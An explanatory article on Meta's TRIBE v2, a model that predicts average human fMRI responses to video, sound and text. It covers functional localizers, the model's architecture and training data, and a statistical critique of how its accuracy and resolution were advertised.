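# Reproducing classic brain-scanning experiments in simulation with Meta's TRIBE v2

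## Brain scans, functional localizers and the March 2026 release

TRIBE v2, which Meta released on 26 March 2026, is an artificial intelligence model that predicts the brain scan an average person would produce in response to video, sound or language. Its developers used it in place of volunteers in classic brain-scanning experiments, including those that neuroscientists use to find the parts of the brain that respond most to faces, places, bodies, written words and language. They gave the model pictures and sentences from these experiments and compared its predictions with scans of people who had done the real ones. The model reproduced many of the known results. How much this matters depends on what such experiments measure in people, and on how researchers get from a noisy recording to a claim that a region responds most to faces.

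### What fMRI measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity indirectly, by measuring changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a patch of tissue become more active, nearby vessels deliver more oxygen than the tissue uses. Hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, hardly disturbs a magnetic field until it gives up its oxygen, so this surplus raises the signal that the scanner picks up. Researchers call this the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. The scanner samples it every second or two in many thousands of small cubes of tissue, called voxels. Even a voxel 1.5 millimeters across holds tens of thousands of neurons, and the scanner registers only their combined effect on the blood.

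Blood flow also responds slowly, so the BOLD signal peaks roughly five seconds after a stimulus. D'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) build this lag into TRIBE v2, which they introduced in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*. After a picture appears for one second, the signal rises for several seconds and takes even longer to fade. If pictures follow one another quickly, the responses overlap and researchers have to separate them statistically. fMRI cannot recover the millisecond timing of neurons' firing.

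The hump is also small, often around one percent of the signal, and the scans are noisy. According to The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images, sounds*, heartbeat, head movement and scanner artifacts distort individual scans, so researchers repeat a stimulus and average the results. If the noise is independent from one trial to the next and has standard deviation σ, the noise left in the mean of n trials is σ/√n. Suppose a face raises the signal by 1 unit and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 units. A single trial is close to useless because the noise is twice the size of the response. Averaging 100 trials reduces the noise to 2/√100 = 0.2 units, a fifth of the response.

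Averaging over people reduces noise in the same way, but it also removes features peculiar to one person's brain. A region may sit a centimeter further forward in one person than in another, and averaging then blurs it. Pinho, Amadon and colleagues (2018), in *Individual Brain Charting, a high-resolution fMRI dataset for cognitive mapping*, point out that such differences weaken statistical tests on groups and make it harder to assign a function to a location. In the simulated experiments, TRIBE v2 predicts a group-average response, which is less noisy than any one person's scan but may not accurately represent any individual's response.

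### Contrasts and functional localizers

Much of the visual cortex responds to any picture, so a strong response to faces does not show that a region is specialized for faces. Researchers therefore subtract the response to one condition from the response to another at each point in the brain. The difference is called a contrast. A functional localizer is a short standard experiment whose contrast finds a region with a known function.

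A vertex is a point on a computer model of the cortex, the brain's folded outer surface. TRIBE v2 uses a surface with 20,484 vertices. The numbers below are the average responses of two invented vertices to five kinds of picture, in percent change of the BOLD signal.

| | Faces | Places | Bodies | Objects | Characters | Mean of the four non-face categories | Contrast, faces minus that mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
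| Vertex A | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Vertex B | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.10 | 0.00 |

Vertex B responds slightly more to faces than vertex A does, but its contrast is zero because it responds about as much to everything else. Vertex A is face-selective even though it also responds to bodies, half as strongly as it does to faces.

With real recordings the responses in such a table are themselves estimates. Researchers usually obtain them from a general linear model, which treats the signal y at one point of the brain as a weighted sum:

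y(t) = β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t) + … + nuisance terms + error

Each x is the expected time course for one condition, made by blurring the times its pictures appeared with the standard shape of the slow blood response. Each weight β is the estimated strength of the response to that condition. The nuisance terms account for head motion, slow drifts and similar effects. The contrast is β for faces minus the mean of the other four βs. Dividing it by its standard error gives a t-value. With a standard error of 0.25, vertex A has t = 1.25/0.25 = 5 and vertex B has t = 0. For the dataset Meta compared its simulations against, *Individual Brain Charting* (Ponce, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) converts t-values to z-scores, so that results from different numbers of observations share one scale. A map of these scores over the whole cortex is a contrast map. A high score can come from a large difference or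 from a modest one measured very precisely, so a contrast map does not show only how strongly each place responded.

The choice of comparison matters as much as the stimulus of interest. In *Face-Specific Processing in the Human Fusiform Gyrus*, McCarthy, Puce and colleagues (1997) found that pictures of flowers activated the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain, in both hemispheres when shown among meaningless non-objects, but not when shown among ordinary objects. A smaller patch, mainly in the right hemisphere, responded specifically to faces.

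### The regions that localizers find

That patch overlaps with the best known of the selective regions, the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other things. Nancy Kanwisher, Josephine McDermott and Marvin Chun named it in 1997, the same year McCarthy and colleagues published their own result, though brain-imaging studies of face recognition go back further. Researchers still disagree about whether the region is specialized for faces or serves expertise, with faces activating it because nearly everyone has a lifetime of practice with them. *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles a result …* sets out this disagreement (Greebles are invented creatures that experimenters train people to tell apart). A localizer does not settle it, because it finds the region whichever view is right.

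The parahippocampal place area, further toward the middle of the brain's underside, responds to scenes such as rooms, streets and landscapes. Epstein and Kanwisher first reported it in *A cortical representation of the local visual environment* (1998), and found that it responded weakly to single objects and not at all to faces. The extrastriate body area, on the outer side of the brain toward the back, responds to human bodies and body parts. Paul Downing, Kanwisher and colleagues first described it in 2001. The visual word-form area, usually in the left hemisphere near the fusiform gyrus, responds to written words. Laurent Cohen, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues named it in 2000.

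The language network is a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, mainly on the left in most people, that respond to meaningful language whether a person hears it or reads it. Paul Broca in 1861 and Carl Wernicke in 1874 inferred two parts of it from patients whose brain damage had impaired their speech or comprehension. In 2010, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues published a localizer that finds the network in individual people by comparing brain responses to sentences with responses to strings of made-up words.

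### Encoding models and in silico experiments

An encoding model predicts the brain's response to a stimulus. Most current ones reuse a neural network built for another purpose, such as recognizing images or continuing a text. Researchers run the stimulus through that network, record its internal activity, and fit a mapping from this activity to the fMRI recordings of people who received the same stimulus. TRIBE v2 does this with three existing networks, one each for video, sound and text.

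Decoding runs in the opposite direction, from brain activity to content. According to The Decoder, in the year before the release Meta's researchers used non-invasive brain recordings to reconstruct sentences that people were typing, with up to 80 percent accuracy. A decoder requires a new brain recording each time someone uses it, whereas an encoding model requires recordings only for training and testing and afterward runs on stimuli alone.

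An encoding model is also not a biophysical simulation of the brain. A biophysical simulation starts from equations for the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane and for the connections between cells, and computes the resulting activity. TRIBE v2 contains no simulated neurons or blood vessels. d'Ascoli and colleagues say they derived their approach "not from first principles" but from a direct mapping between brain responses and existing AI systems. If the model predicts a stronger response to faces in the fusiform gyrus, the prediction comes from regularities in its training recordings and in those AI systems, regardless of the mechanism in the brain.

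An in silico experiment uses an encoding model's predictions in place of brain scans of people. (The name is modeled on *in vivo* and *in vitro* and refers to the silicon in computer chips.) The researcher picks the stimuli, feeds them to the model with the timing of a scanning session, collects the predicted BOLD signal and computes the contrast much as they would with real scanner data.

*Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that Meta, Stanford University, the brain-implant company Neuralink and others released or began building large predictive models of human or mouse brains in 2026. Neuroscientists disagree about whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it. Some of the newer designs combine encoding and decoding. Adeli (2026), in *Noema*, presents a single model of the visual brain that can predict responses to images, decode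 what a person saw, or complete a partial pattern of activity. Researchers can also change the activity predicted for one region and compute how the other regions would respond, an experiment that is hard to do in a person. Adeli proposes using the model to screen hypotheses.

### The Individual Brain Charting dataset

Checking a simulated experiment requires a real one to compare it with, preferably many done in the same way. Individual Brain Charting (IBC), a public fMRI dataset, provides them. The project began in 2014 at the NeuroSpin center in Saclay, near Paris. Its founders wanted an atlas of brain functions, but assembling one from the literature would have meant combining tasks from different studies, each with different people and a different scanner. Pinho and colleagues therefore recruited 12 people, ten men and two women aged 26 to 40, and scanned them repeatedly. The first release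 covered 59 experimental conditions. Participants pressed buttons, did subtraction in their heads, read and listened to sentences, judged whether faces looked trustworthy, and watched animated triangles that seemed to interact.

By the fifth release the collection had grown to 67 tasks and 530 contrasts, with up to 40 hours of scans per person. Ponce and colleagues added tasks on spatial navigation, gambling, mathematics and working memory, among others. They also added FaceBody, the localizer that matters most for Meta's simulations of vision. Participants saw the five categories in the table above, each in two varieties: adult and child faces, corridors and houses, whole bodies and limbs, cars and musical instruments, numbers and words. The pictures came in blocks of twelve, each block showing one variety. To stay alert, participants pressed a button whenever a picture reappeared as its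 own mirror image. The task consisted of four runs of seven and a half minutes each.

Some participants had left the project by then, and nine people completed FaceBody. Meta compared its predictions with an average over IBC participants, so the real result for this task comes from at most nine brains. Averaging also loses much of what sets IBC apart, since the project's founders chose to scan a few people at length to avoid blending different brains. Ponce and colleagues found that task condition and participant identity both clearly contributed to the variation among their contrast maps. Condition mostly had the larger effect, especially in visual and auditory areas. An average therefore represents individuals more reliably in sensory cortex than in regions where people differ more.

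IBC was not used to train TRIBE v2, whose training recordings come from people who watched videos or listened to stories. EBRAINS, the European data platform that hosts the dataset, recommends it for validating "AI-driven models of neural activity" in *Individual Brain Charting*, its notice of the fifth release.

### What Meta released and what it claimed

On 26 March 2026 Meta published the *TRIBE v2* paper, code, model weights (the learned numerical values) and an interactive web demo. The license, CC BY-NC, lets anyone use and adapt the material for non-commercial purposes. The model's download page at first listed a license that also allows commercial use, and Meta corrected it the next day. The released model makes predictions for the "average" subject, according to its instructions. A version of the paper dated 7 May 2026 appeared on the preprint server arXiv that month.

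In its announcement, *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026), Meta called the model "a digital twin of human neural activity" and advertised a 70-fold increase in resolution over similar models. The May version of the paper lists 20,484 points on the cortex and 8,802 voxels beneath it, against 1,000 areas for the model's predecessor, which is an increase of about 30-fold. The announcement also mentions a dataset of more than 700 healthy volunteers, and news reports, including The Decoder's and heise online's *Meta FAIR*, said the model was trained on that many people. According to the paper, 25 people supplied the 452 hours of recordings used for training, and data from the other 695 were used to test the model.

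Meta made its boldest claim near the top of the announcement, writing that TRIBE v2 enables neuroscientists and clinical researchers "to test theories without requiring human subjects". This suggests that a simulation could take the place of a study. A few paragraphs later, Meta wrote more mildly that researchers can test hypotheses rapidly "without the need for human subjects in every experiment", which suggests only that a simulation could spare them some of the scanning. In the paper, d'Ascoli and colleagues stay closer to the milder claim. They propose using the model to screen experiments before anyone runs them in a scanner and to get more statistical power out of existing data.

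## How TRIBE v2 predicts a brain response

TRIBE v2 needs a video clip's moving picture, its soundtrack and a transcript with the time of each word. According to Brain Encoding Response Generator's *fmri-dascoli_2026-tribe_v2*, a guide to running the model with an independent toolkit, the user supplies only the video file. The software extracts the audio and uses speech recognition to find the words and their timings. If the user supplies only text, the software first converts it to synthetic speech.

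### From film clip to features

TRIBE v2 processes video with V-JEPA 2, sound with Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0, and text with Llama 3.2, a language model with three billion parameters. Meta's team kept these three existing networks frozen, so training on brain recordings did not change them. Researchers call the numbers that make up a network's internal activity its "features".

The software computes features twice a second. For video, V-JEPA 2 receives 64 frames covering the previous four seconds, so the features at second 30 describe seconds 26 to 30 of the film. For text, Llama 3.2 receives each word with up to 1,024 preceding words, so "bank" produces different features in a conversation about a loan than in one about a river. If several words fall in the same half second, the software adds their features.

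Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0 processes the soundtrack in chunks of up to 60 seconds. d'Ascoli and colleagues note that because it processes each chunk as a whole, its features at any moment carry information about later sounds as well as earlier ones. TRIBE v2's prediction of a brain response can therefore draw on sounds the listener has not yet heard, which makes the model a poor tool for studying the exact order of events in the brain.

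The three networks produce far more numbers than the rest of the model uses. *Add model card, safetensors weights, config, build_args and fsaverage5 mesh*, an outside programmer's conversion of the released model to another file format, lists two sets of features per network. Each set has 3,072 numbers for text, 1,024 for sound and 1,408 for video, which makes 11,008 numbers in total every half second. (The paper gives different sizes for text, 2,048, and video, 1,280.) The conversion's settings suggest that both sets come from the later half of each network's layers. Early layers in such networks tend to capture simple properties such as edges or pitch, and later layers more abstract ones, so the released model may receive relatively little information about simple properties.

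A trained linear layer then reduces each stream to 384 numbers, each a weighted sum of that stream's features. The model puts the three results side by side, which gives 3 × 384 = 1,152 numbers. The kitchen scene is now a table with 200 time steps and 1,152 numbers at each step.

### From features to a predicted scan

This table goes into an eight-layer transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. In each layer, every time step collects information from the other steps in the 100-second window, and the content of the steps determines how much each one contributes, so a line spoken at second 12 can affect the prediction for second 20. The model then averages neighboring steps, leaving one list of numbers per second.

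The output layer turns that list into a brain response. For a vertex v at second t, it computes

ŷᵥ(t) = wᵥ · h(t) + bᵥ

Here h(t) is the list of numbers from the transformer, which is the same for every vertex. Each vertex v has its own weights wᵥ and constant bᵥ. If some combination of numbers in h(t) tends to be high when a face is on screen, a large positive weight on that combination can make a vertex in the fusiform face area face-selective in the model. These weights contain everything the model has learned about where in the cortex a response occurs. The layer predicts responses for 20,484 vertices, 10,242 in each hemisphere.

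d'Ascoli and colleagues also predict 8,802 voxels in eight regions beneath the cortex, among them the hippocampus, the amygdala and the thalamus. Accuracy there was two to three times lower than in the cortex. One of the eight, the lateral ventricles, consists of fluid-filled cavities without neurons, so any signal the model predicts there must come from something else, such as blood flow or neighboring tissue. Meta provides separate training scripts for the cortex and for the regions beneath it, and the released weights have only the 20,484 cortical outputs. Anyone who downloads the model and wants to simulate a response in the amygdala would have to train that part first.

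To find out what the transformer contributes, d'Ascoli and colleagues replaced it with a linear filter that covers nine seconds of the stimulus and trained this simpler model on the same features. The full model predicted held-out recordings significantly better in every dataset.

### What the model learns to minimize

During training, the model predicts a person's brain response to a stretch of film or speech that they watched or heard in a scanner. The training program compares the prediction ŷ with the recording y and adjusts the weights to reduce the mean squared error, the average of (ŷ − y)² over all points and seconds. The frozen networks always give the same features for the same clip, so Meta's team computed the features once and stored them. Computing them took 24 hours on 128 graphics processors, and training then took about a day on one.

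Before training, the team shifted the recordings by five seconds to allow for the delay in blood flow. To predict the scan from second 0 to second 100, the model receives the film from second −5 to second 95. The shift roughly aligns the peak of a response with its cause, and the transformer learns the rest of the slow rise and fall from data. The released software keeps the shift in its output, so its prediction for second 30 of the kitchen scene is the response a scanner would record at about second 35.

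The team also rescaled the recording at each vertex, session by session, to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, which puts vertices with strong and weak fluctuations on the same scale. A predicted value of 0.5 means half a standard deviation above that vertex's average, not a 0.5% rise in the BOLD signal. They removed slow drifts too, because a model with a 100-second window could score better by predicting the drift, without predicting any response to the film. This lowered the scores, but d'Ascoli and colleagues consider them more meaningful.

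The model has to work with missing streams, as with a podcast, which has no picture, or a silent film, which has no speech. The team trained it for this using modality dropout. In each training example, the program replaces each stream with zeros with probability p = 0.3, and draws again if all three would disappear. For a clip with picture, sound and speech, all three remain about 35 percent of the time, two remain 45 percent and only one remains 19 percent. Some training examples therefore contain only pictures, which is the kind of input the model must handle to simulate a face localizer.

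Each stream carries information that the others lack. When d'Ascoli and colleagues trained versions of the model on one stream each, video gave the best average score across the cortex, followed by sound and then text, but text did best in the language areas and much of the prefrontal cortex. Combining the streams helped most where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, raising the score there by up to 50 percent over the best single stream.

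### The unseen-subject layer

Two people watching the kitchen scene will produce different scans, partly because their brains differ in layout. TRIBE v2 therefore has a separate output layer for each person in the training data, but uses the same transformer for everyone. This works for people the model has data on, but a simulated experiment is supposed to show how a typical volunteer's brain would respond.

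For that purpose the team trained one more output layer, shared across people. With probability p = 0.1, the training program sends the transformer's output through this layer instead of the one for the person whose recording it is using. Meta's *Source code for neuraltrain.models.common* calls it the "dropout subject" and stores it as an extra set of weights beside the individual ones. With 25 people in training, the shared layer is the 26th. It learns its own weights from about a tenth of the examples, rather than averaging the other 25 layers. The model uses only this layer in unseen-subject mode, which Meta used for all its simulated experiments.

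The layer's predictions resemble a group average because training minimizes squared error. Suppose three people watch the same moment and their responses at one vertex are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1. The model has to give a single prediction c without knowing whose scan it will be compared with. The total error is (0.2 − c)² + (0.5 − c)² + (1.1 − c)², which is smallest when c is the mean, 0.6. Predicting the middle response, 0.5, would raise the total from 0.42 to 0.45. Over many examples, training pushes the shared layer toward people's mean response. D'Ascoli and colleagues tested how well this works for hundreds of people outside the training data.

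To examine the shared layer, Meta's researchers split its weights into five components with a statistical method that searches for independent patterns. The components' maps resembled five brain networks that the model had been given no labels for: the primary auditory cortex, the language network, an area that responds to motion, the visual system and the default mode network, a set of regions best known for being active when people rest.

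The released files contain only the shared layer. The conversion of the weights lists a single "average subject", and the size of Meta's original file is consistent with this. The file is 709 megabytes, enough for about 177 million numbers at four bytes each. An output layer in the released design has 2,048 × 20,484 weights, or about 42 million, so layers for 25 people would have more than a billion.

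### Training on 25 people, testing on 695

The 452 hours of training recordings come from four datasets, each with few people and many hours per person. The largest, Courtois NeuroMod, has 269 hours of fMRI from four people who watched six seasons of *Friends* and four films, including *The Bourne Supremacy* and *Hidden Figures*. Another has 86 hours from eight people who listened to stories from the podcast *The Moth*. BoldMoments has 62 hours from ten people who watched three-second video clips, and the fourth dataset has 35 hours from three people who watched silent videos.

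The test recordings come from many more people, 695 in all, and total about 666 hours, or about an hour per person on average. Eighty-six people watched full-length films, 176 watched film material in the Human Connectome Project, 112 listened to *The Little Prince*, and 321 listened to stories in a collection called Narratives. d'Ascoli and colleagues split the data this way because earlier work had found that models learn better from many hours per person, whereas a reliable group average requires many people.

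The two groups together total 720 people and about 1,118 hours, which the paper's abstract describes as one "unified dataset". News outlets and others have mistaken this total for the training data. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026), a study that used the released weights, describes the model as trained on more than 700 individuals. Brain Encoding Response Generator gives the correct figure of 25 in its paragraph on training data, but its performance section reports training "across 720 subjects". The released configuration confirms the figure of 25, since it lists only the four training datasets and numbers their participants from 0 to 24. The team also trained further copies of the model on up to an hour of data from each test participant, to see whether it could adapt to individuals, but the simulated experiments did not use those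 copies.

The "average" brain in the simulations is therefore an average over few people, who did not all receive the same stimuli. The shared layer learned about long films with dialogue from four people and about stories without pictures from eight. The four NeuroMod participants supplied nearly 60 percent of all training hours, though Meta's code includes a step for weighting subjects that may reduce their influence. None of the datasets contains still pictures shown one at a time, as in a visual localizer, and the BoldMoments clips were even chosen to contain movement. To predict the response to a photograph of a face, TRIBE v2 has to generalize from moving faces.

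### TRIBE v1 and the "70x" figure

TRIBE v2 grew out of a model that the same group built for Algonauts 2025, a contest in which 263 teams used the NeuroMod recordings to try to predict four people's fMRI responses to films. *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry, now known as TRIBE v1. That model already combined video, sound and text in a transformer, but it learned from only those four people and had no layer for unseen subjects.

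TRIBE v1 won by a small margin in absolute terms, though the 2025 paper calls it "a significant margin over competitors". It averaged 0.2146, and the next three teams scored 0.2096, 0.2094 and 0.2085. Its score varied much more from person to person than the gap between teams, ranging from 0.172 to 0.238, and the third-placed team did better for the person with the lowest score. *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners* (2025) cites several of the competing designs, including the third-placed one, which used recurrent networks, an older type that processes a sequence step by step. *Improving Multimodal Brain Encoding Model with Dynamic Subject-awareness Routing* (2025) compared TRIBE with two general-purpose networks that combine several kinds of input, attaching the same output stage to each. Accuracy followed a similar pattern across the cortex in all three. A nonlinear model clearly beats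 a linear one on these data, but the choice among nonlinear designs seems to matter much less.

The contest divided the cortex into 1,000 parcels, so TRIBE v1 predicted 1,000 values per time step. TRIBE v2 predicts 29,286, roughly 30 times as many, including values for subcortical voxels. The released weights cover only the cortex and predict 20 times as many values as TRIBE v1. Meta advertised a 70-fold increase over unnamed "similar models". It could have used a baseline coarser than TRIBE v1, since 29,286 is 70 times about 420.

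More output points do not necessarily add a proportional amount of detail. The team computed each vertex's value from scan data within 3 millimeters of it, and the shared output layer blurs differences in layout between individual brains, as any group average does.

### What the model leaves out

V-JEPA 2 divides each frame into small patches and computes features for every patch. Keeping every patch's features would have required too much memory, so Meta's team averaged them over the whole image. Suppose there were only four patches, from left to right, and one feature measured how much each patch looks like a face. A face at the far left might give (8, 0, 0, 0) and a face at the far right (0, 0, 0, 8). The average is 2 in both cases, so the rest of the model receives the same number and makes the same prediction.

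In a person, those two faces produce different responses. In the early visual areas, neighboring points in the field of view activate neighboring points on the cortex, and the left half of the view goes to the right hemisphere. d'Ascoli and colleagues expected the averaging to hurt their predictions in these areas. Some information about position may survive if a patch's features already depend on where it lies in the image, and outside researchers have since tested how much survives. Averaging does less harm to the category localizers because they compare what pictures show, not where it appears.

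The model also predicts responses from the picture, sound and words alone, with no input for what a person is trying to do. If people see the same faces twice, first just looking at them and then judging whether each one seems trustworthy, a scanner could pick up a difference between the two conditions. Given the same pictures with the same timing, TRIBE v2 predicts identical responses, so the contrast is exactly zero at every vertex. The model also has no input for whether a person is pressing a button, doing mental arithmetic or making a gambling decision, so it can't simulate many of the tasks in Individual Brain Charting.

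d'Ascoli and colleagues describe the model as treating the brain as "a passive observer of naturalistic stimuli", and call this a more fundamental limitation than the missing senses, which include touch, smell and balance. The recordings come from healthy volunteers, and the model does not represent how brains develop or how disease changes them. A simulated face localizer for a child, or for a patient after a stroke, would return the same map as for a healthy adult.

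## What it means to match the average brain better than one person's scan

TRIBE v2's shared output layer gives the same prediction for everyone, so d'Ascoli and colleagues tested it against the average response of a whole group. At each point of the cortex, they computed the group-level correlation between the predicted time course and the average of everyone's recordings of the same film or story. For comparison, they correlated each person's recording with the average of everyone else's and called the result that person's "group-predictivity". They left the person out of the average because otherwise the noise in that person's scan would be in both the recording and the average, which would raise the score.

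In all four test datasets, the model's group-level correlation was higher than most people's group-predictivity. The gap was widest for the Human Connectome Project films, where the model reached nearly 0.4, about twice the median person's score. The 176 people in this dataset lay in a 7-tesla scanner, which gives a clearer signal than the 3-tesla scanners used for the other three datasets. According to *Stimulus Selection Influences Prediction of Individual Phenotypes in Naturalistic Conditions*, the participants watched 13 clips of two to five minutes, some from Hollywood films such as *Inception* and *Home Alone* and others from independent films.

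Outside researchers have repeated part of this test. Moussa and Toneva (2026), who introduced a rival model for predicting brain responses to speech in *RABBiT*, also ran the released TRIBE v2 weights on several stories from the Narratives dataset. Their group-level correlations fell within the range that Meta's team had reported.

The Decoder opened its article by writing that the model often matched the typical brain response "better than any single person's scan". It explained later in the article that the result holds for most people, not all. Readers could take either wording to mean that the model is more accurate than a scanner, which does not follow.

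### Why one scan is easy to beat

A simplified example shows why. Suppose that at some point of the cortex every recording is the sum of a shared signal, identical in everyone, and noise that is independent from person to person. The shared signal has variance 1, the noise has variance 24, and there are 176 people. One person's recording then has variance 25. The average of the other 175 has variance 1 + 24/175 ≈ 1.14, because averaging shrinks the noise and leaves the signal alone. The two have only the shared signal in common, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is

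1/√(25 × 1.14) ≈ 0.19

This is close to the median person's score in the Human Connectome Project.

Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because the average of all 176 recordings still contains a little noise. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the noise ceiling, the highest score any model could reach, as √(S/(S + N/n)) for signal variance S, noise variance N and n recordings. Here it is √(1/(1 + 24/176)) ≈ 0.94. A model that scores 0.4 therefore correlates with the shared signal at 0.4/0.94 ≈ 0.43, which means it captures about 18 percent of the signal's variance (the square of the correlation).

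| Estimate of the shared signal | Correlation with it | Share of its variance captured |
|---|---|---|
| One person's scan | 0.20 | 4% |
| Model with a group-level correlation of 0.4 | 0.43 | 18% |
| Average of 6 people's scans | 0.45 | 20% |
| Average of 20 people's scans | 0.67 | 45% |
| Average of 176 people's scans | 0.94 | 88% |

The model beats one scan by a wide margin and still misses more than four fifths of the signal. Scans of six people would do slightly better. (The 18 percent is not an estimate of TRIBE v2's real accuracy, since the reported 0.4 is an average over many points with different amounts of noise.)

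The comparison also looks different when the model and the group average both have to predict one person's recording. A correlation is the same in both directions, so the average of 175 people also predicts the remaining person's recording at 0.19. The model in the example would predict it at only 0.43 × 0.20 ≈ 0.085, less than half as well. *The “Narratives” fMRI dataset for evaluating models of naturalistic language comprehension* treats the average of the other people as a stand-in for the best possible model that generalizes across people. This sets a ceiling for predicting one person's recording, but a model's correlation with the group average can exceed that ceiling.

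Moussa and Toneva point out that where scans are very noisy, a model can predict poorly and still match the group better than one person's scan does. Their own model, RABBiT, had a group-level correlation of about 0.55 in the primary auditory cortex, while individual listeners correlated with the rest of the group at about 0.27. In the medial prefrontal cortex, RABBiT's correlation was only 0.12, but this was still higher than the individual listeners' 0.07.

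Group size also affects the scores. In one of the test datasets, 86 people each watched one of ten full-length films, so about nine people saw each film. If the example had nine people instead of 176, the noise ceiling would fall to 0.52 and the same model would score 0.22 instead of 0.4. In discussing the Human Connectome Project result, d'Ascoli and colleagues point to the better scanner and the many repetitions of each stimulus, but averaging over 176 people also makes the target less noisy.

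A measured noise ceiling would make such scores easier to interpret, but the TRIBE v2 paper gives none for the test datasets. For TRIBE v1, d'Ascoli and colleagues estimated one from two films that each participant had watched twice, and found that the model's correlation averaged 0.54 of that ceiling. A ratio of correlations has to be squared to give a share of variance, so the model captured about 29 percent of the explainable variance, not the 54 percent they report.

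### What averaging removes and what it keeps

The example treats everything that people do not share as noise. Nastase, Gazzola and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation*, instead split person A's recording into three parts:

x_A(t) = α_A c(t) + β_A id_A(t) + ε_A(t)

Here c(t) is everyone's shared response to the stimulus. id_A(t) is person A's own response to it, which may differ because A interprets a story differently from other listeners or is reminded of something by it. ε_A(t) is noise from head movement, breathing and thoughts unrelated to the story. An average over many people approaches c(t) because the other two parts cancel out. Averaging therefore removes real brain responses along with the noise, including some that would return if the same person heard the story again.

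Suppose that 4 of the 24 units of variance called noise above were a stable response specific to that person. The correlation with the other people would still be 0.19. But a perfect model of this person's brain could predict the recording at √(5/25) ≈ 0.45, whereas a perfect model of the average would reach only 0.20. A person's low group-predictivity may come from a noisy scan or from an unusual brain, and we can't tell which from the number alone. Maier and colleagues show that when people's responses differ, correlating one person with the rest underestimates how well a model could predict that person's responses, however large the group.

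The average also keeps some signal changes that don't come from neural activity. If a tense scene makes most viewers hold their breath, their blood-oxygen signals change at the same moment, and the change remains in the average. Nastase and colleagues warn about such effects. An encoding model can learn to predict them, which raises its group-level correlation.

How much individual response is lost probably depends on the region. Moussa and Toneva correlated each listener's responses with the group average, once with that listener included in the average and once without. Leaving the listener out barely changed the correlation in early auditory areas but lowered it substantially in frontal and parietal language areas, which they take as a sign of individual responses there. The drop is weak evidence, since noise alone can cause it. In the example above, with 20 people and no individual responses,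 leaving the person out lowers the correlation from 0.30 to 0.13. Their better evidence comes from adapting RABBiT to individual listeners, which improved its predictions most in the same language areas. This improvement can't come from noise that never repeats, because learning such noise wouldn't help a model predict new recordings.

Whether the lost responses matter depends on how the predictions are used. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* compared the overall strength of the predicted response with the moments that viewers of 48 YouTube videos replayed most. After correction for position in the video, the correlation was 0.06, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.15. Barada Sahu and Shivesh Pandey, who wrote the paper, think averaging removes the variation needed to link the predictions to behavior. That may be part of the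 reason, but they also trained separate models for individual people, and the agreement among those models' predictions did not track replays either.

### Fine-tuning on an hour of one person's data

To recover some of what the average leaves out, d'Ascoli and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) copies of the model on individual test participants. They made one pass through half of each person's recordings, adjusting all of TRIBE v2's own weights. A full output layer for each of several hundred people would have taken too much memory, so they compressed the shared layer to 128 patterns and gave each person a separate set of about 2.6 million weights on those patterns, instead of tens of millions.

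Fine-tuning raised the scores in all four datasets. The adapted model scored two to four times as high as a linear model trained from scratch on each person's data. The linear model is a weak baseline, though, because it had at most an hour of data to learn from, while TRIBE v2 had already learned from 452 hours of other people's recordings.

Moussa and Toneva measured how quickly that bar rises, using 19 people who listened to a 56-minute story. They compared several models with RABBiT's prediction before any adaptation:

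| Change in accuracy after | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RABBiT, adapted to the person | +21% | +31% | +48% | +56% |
| Linear model, features tuned on brain recordings | −17% | +2% | +28% | +49% |
| Linear model, standard speech features | −30% | −9% | +6% | +26% |

With five minutes of data, a personal linear model is less accurate than a prediction for the average listener. With forty minutes, the better of the two linear models is nearly as accurate as RABBiT. TRIBE v2 was not fine-tuned on the same recordings, so its accuracy may change differently as data is added, but training on other people's data probably helps most when a person has spent little time in the scanner.

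### The linear baseline and the effect of more data

D'Ascoli and colleagues replaced the transformer with a linear filter, which is a fairer comparison because it learned from the same recordings as TRIBE v2. The filter is a version of the finite impulse response model, a standard tool that learns a separate weight for each delay between stimulus and response. It learned more slowly, so the team trained it for up to twice as many passes through the data, but TRIBE v2 still outperformed it.

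The size of this advantage is easier to see in the TRIBE v1 paper, where removing the transformer lowered the average score from 0.31 to 0.23. The full model was therefore about a third better. The "several-fold improvements in accuracy" claimed in the TRIBE v2 abstract fit the comparison with linear models trained from scratch on one person. Part of the gain comes from training on several people together, which also improved the linear baseline.

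TRIBE v2 scored lower beneath the cortex, though still above chance in most regions there. The lower scores don't necessarily mean that the model is worse at predicting those regions. Maier and colleagues note that raw scores depend on both the quality of the model and the reliability of the recordings, and without a noise ceiling for each region, nobody can tell how much of the shortfall comes from noisier scans.

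d'Ascoli and colleagues also trained the model on different amounts of the NeuroMod recordings. Accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of hours per person and had not leveled off at the largest amount. A logarithmic rise means that each doubling of the data adds about the same gain. If going from 10 to 20 hours raised the score by 0.02, the next 0.02 would take another 20 hours and the one after that another 40. The curve must flatten eventually, because no model can exceed the noise ceiling.

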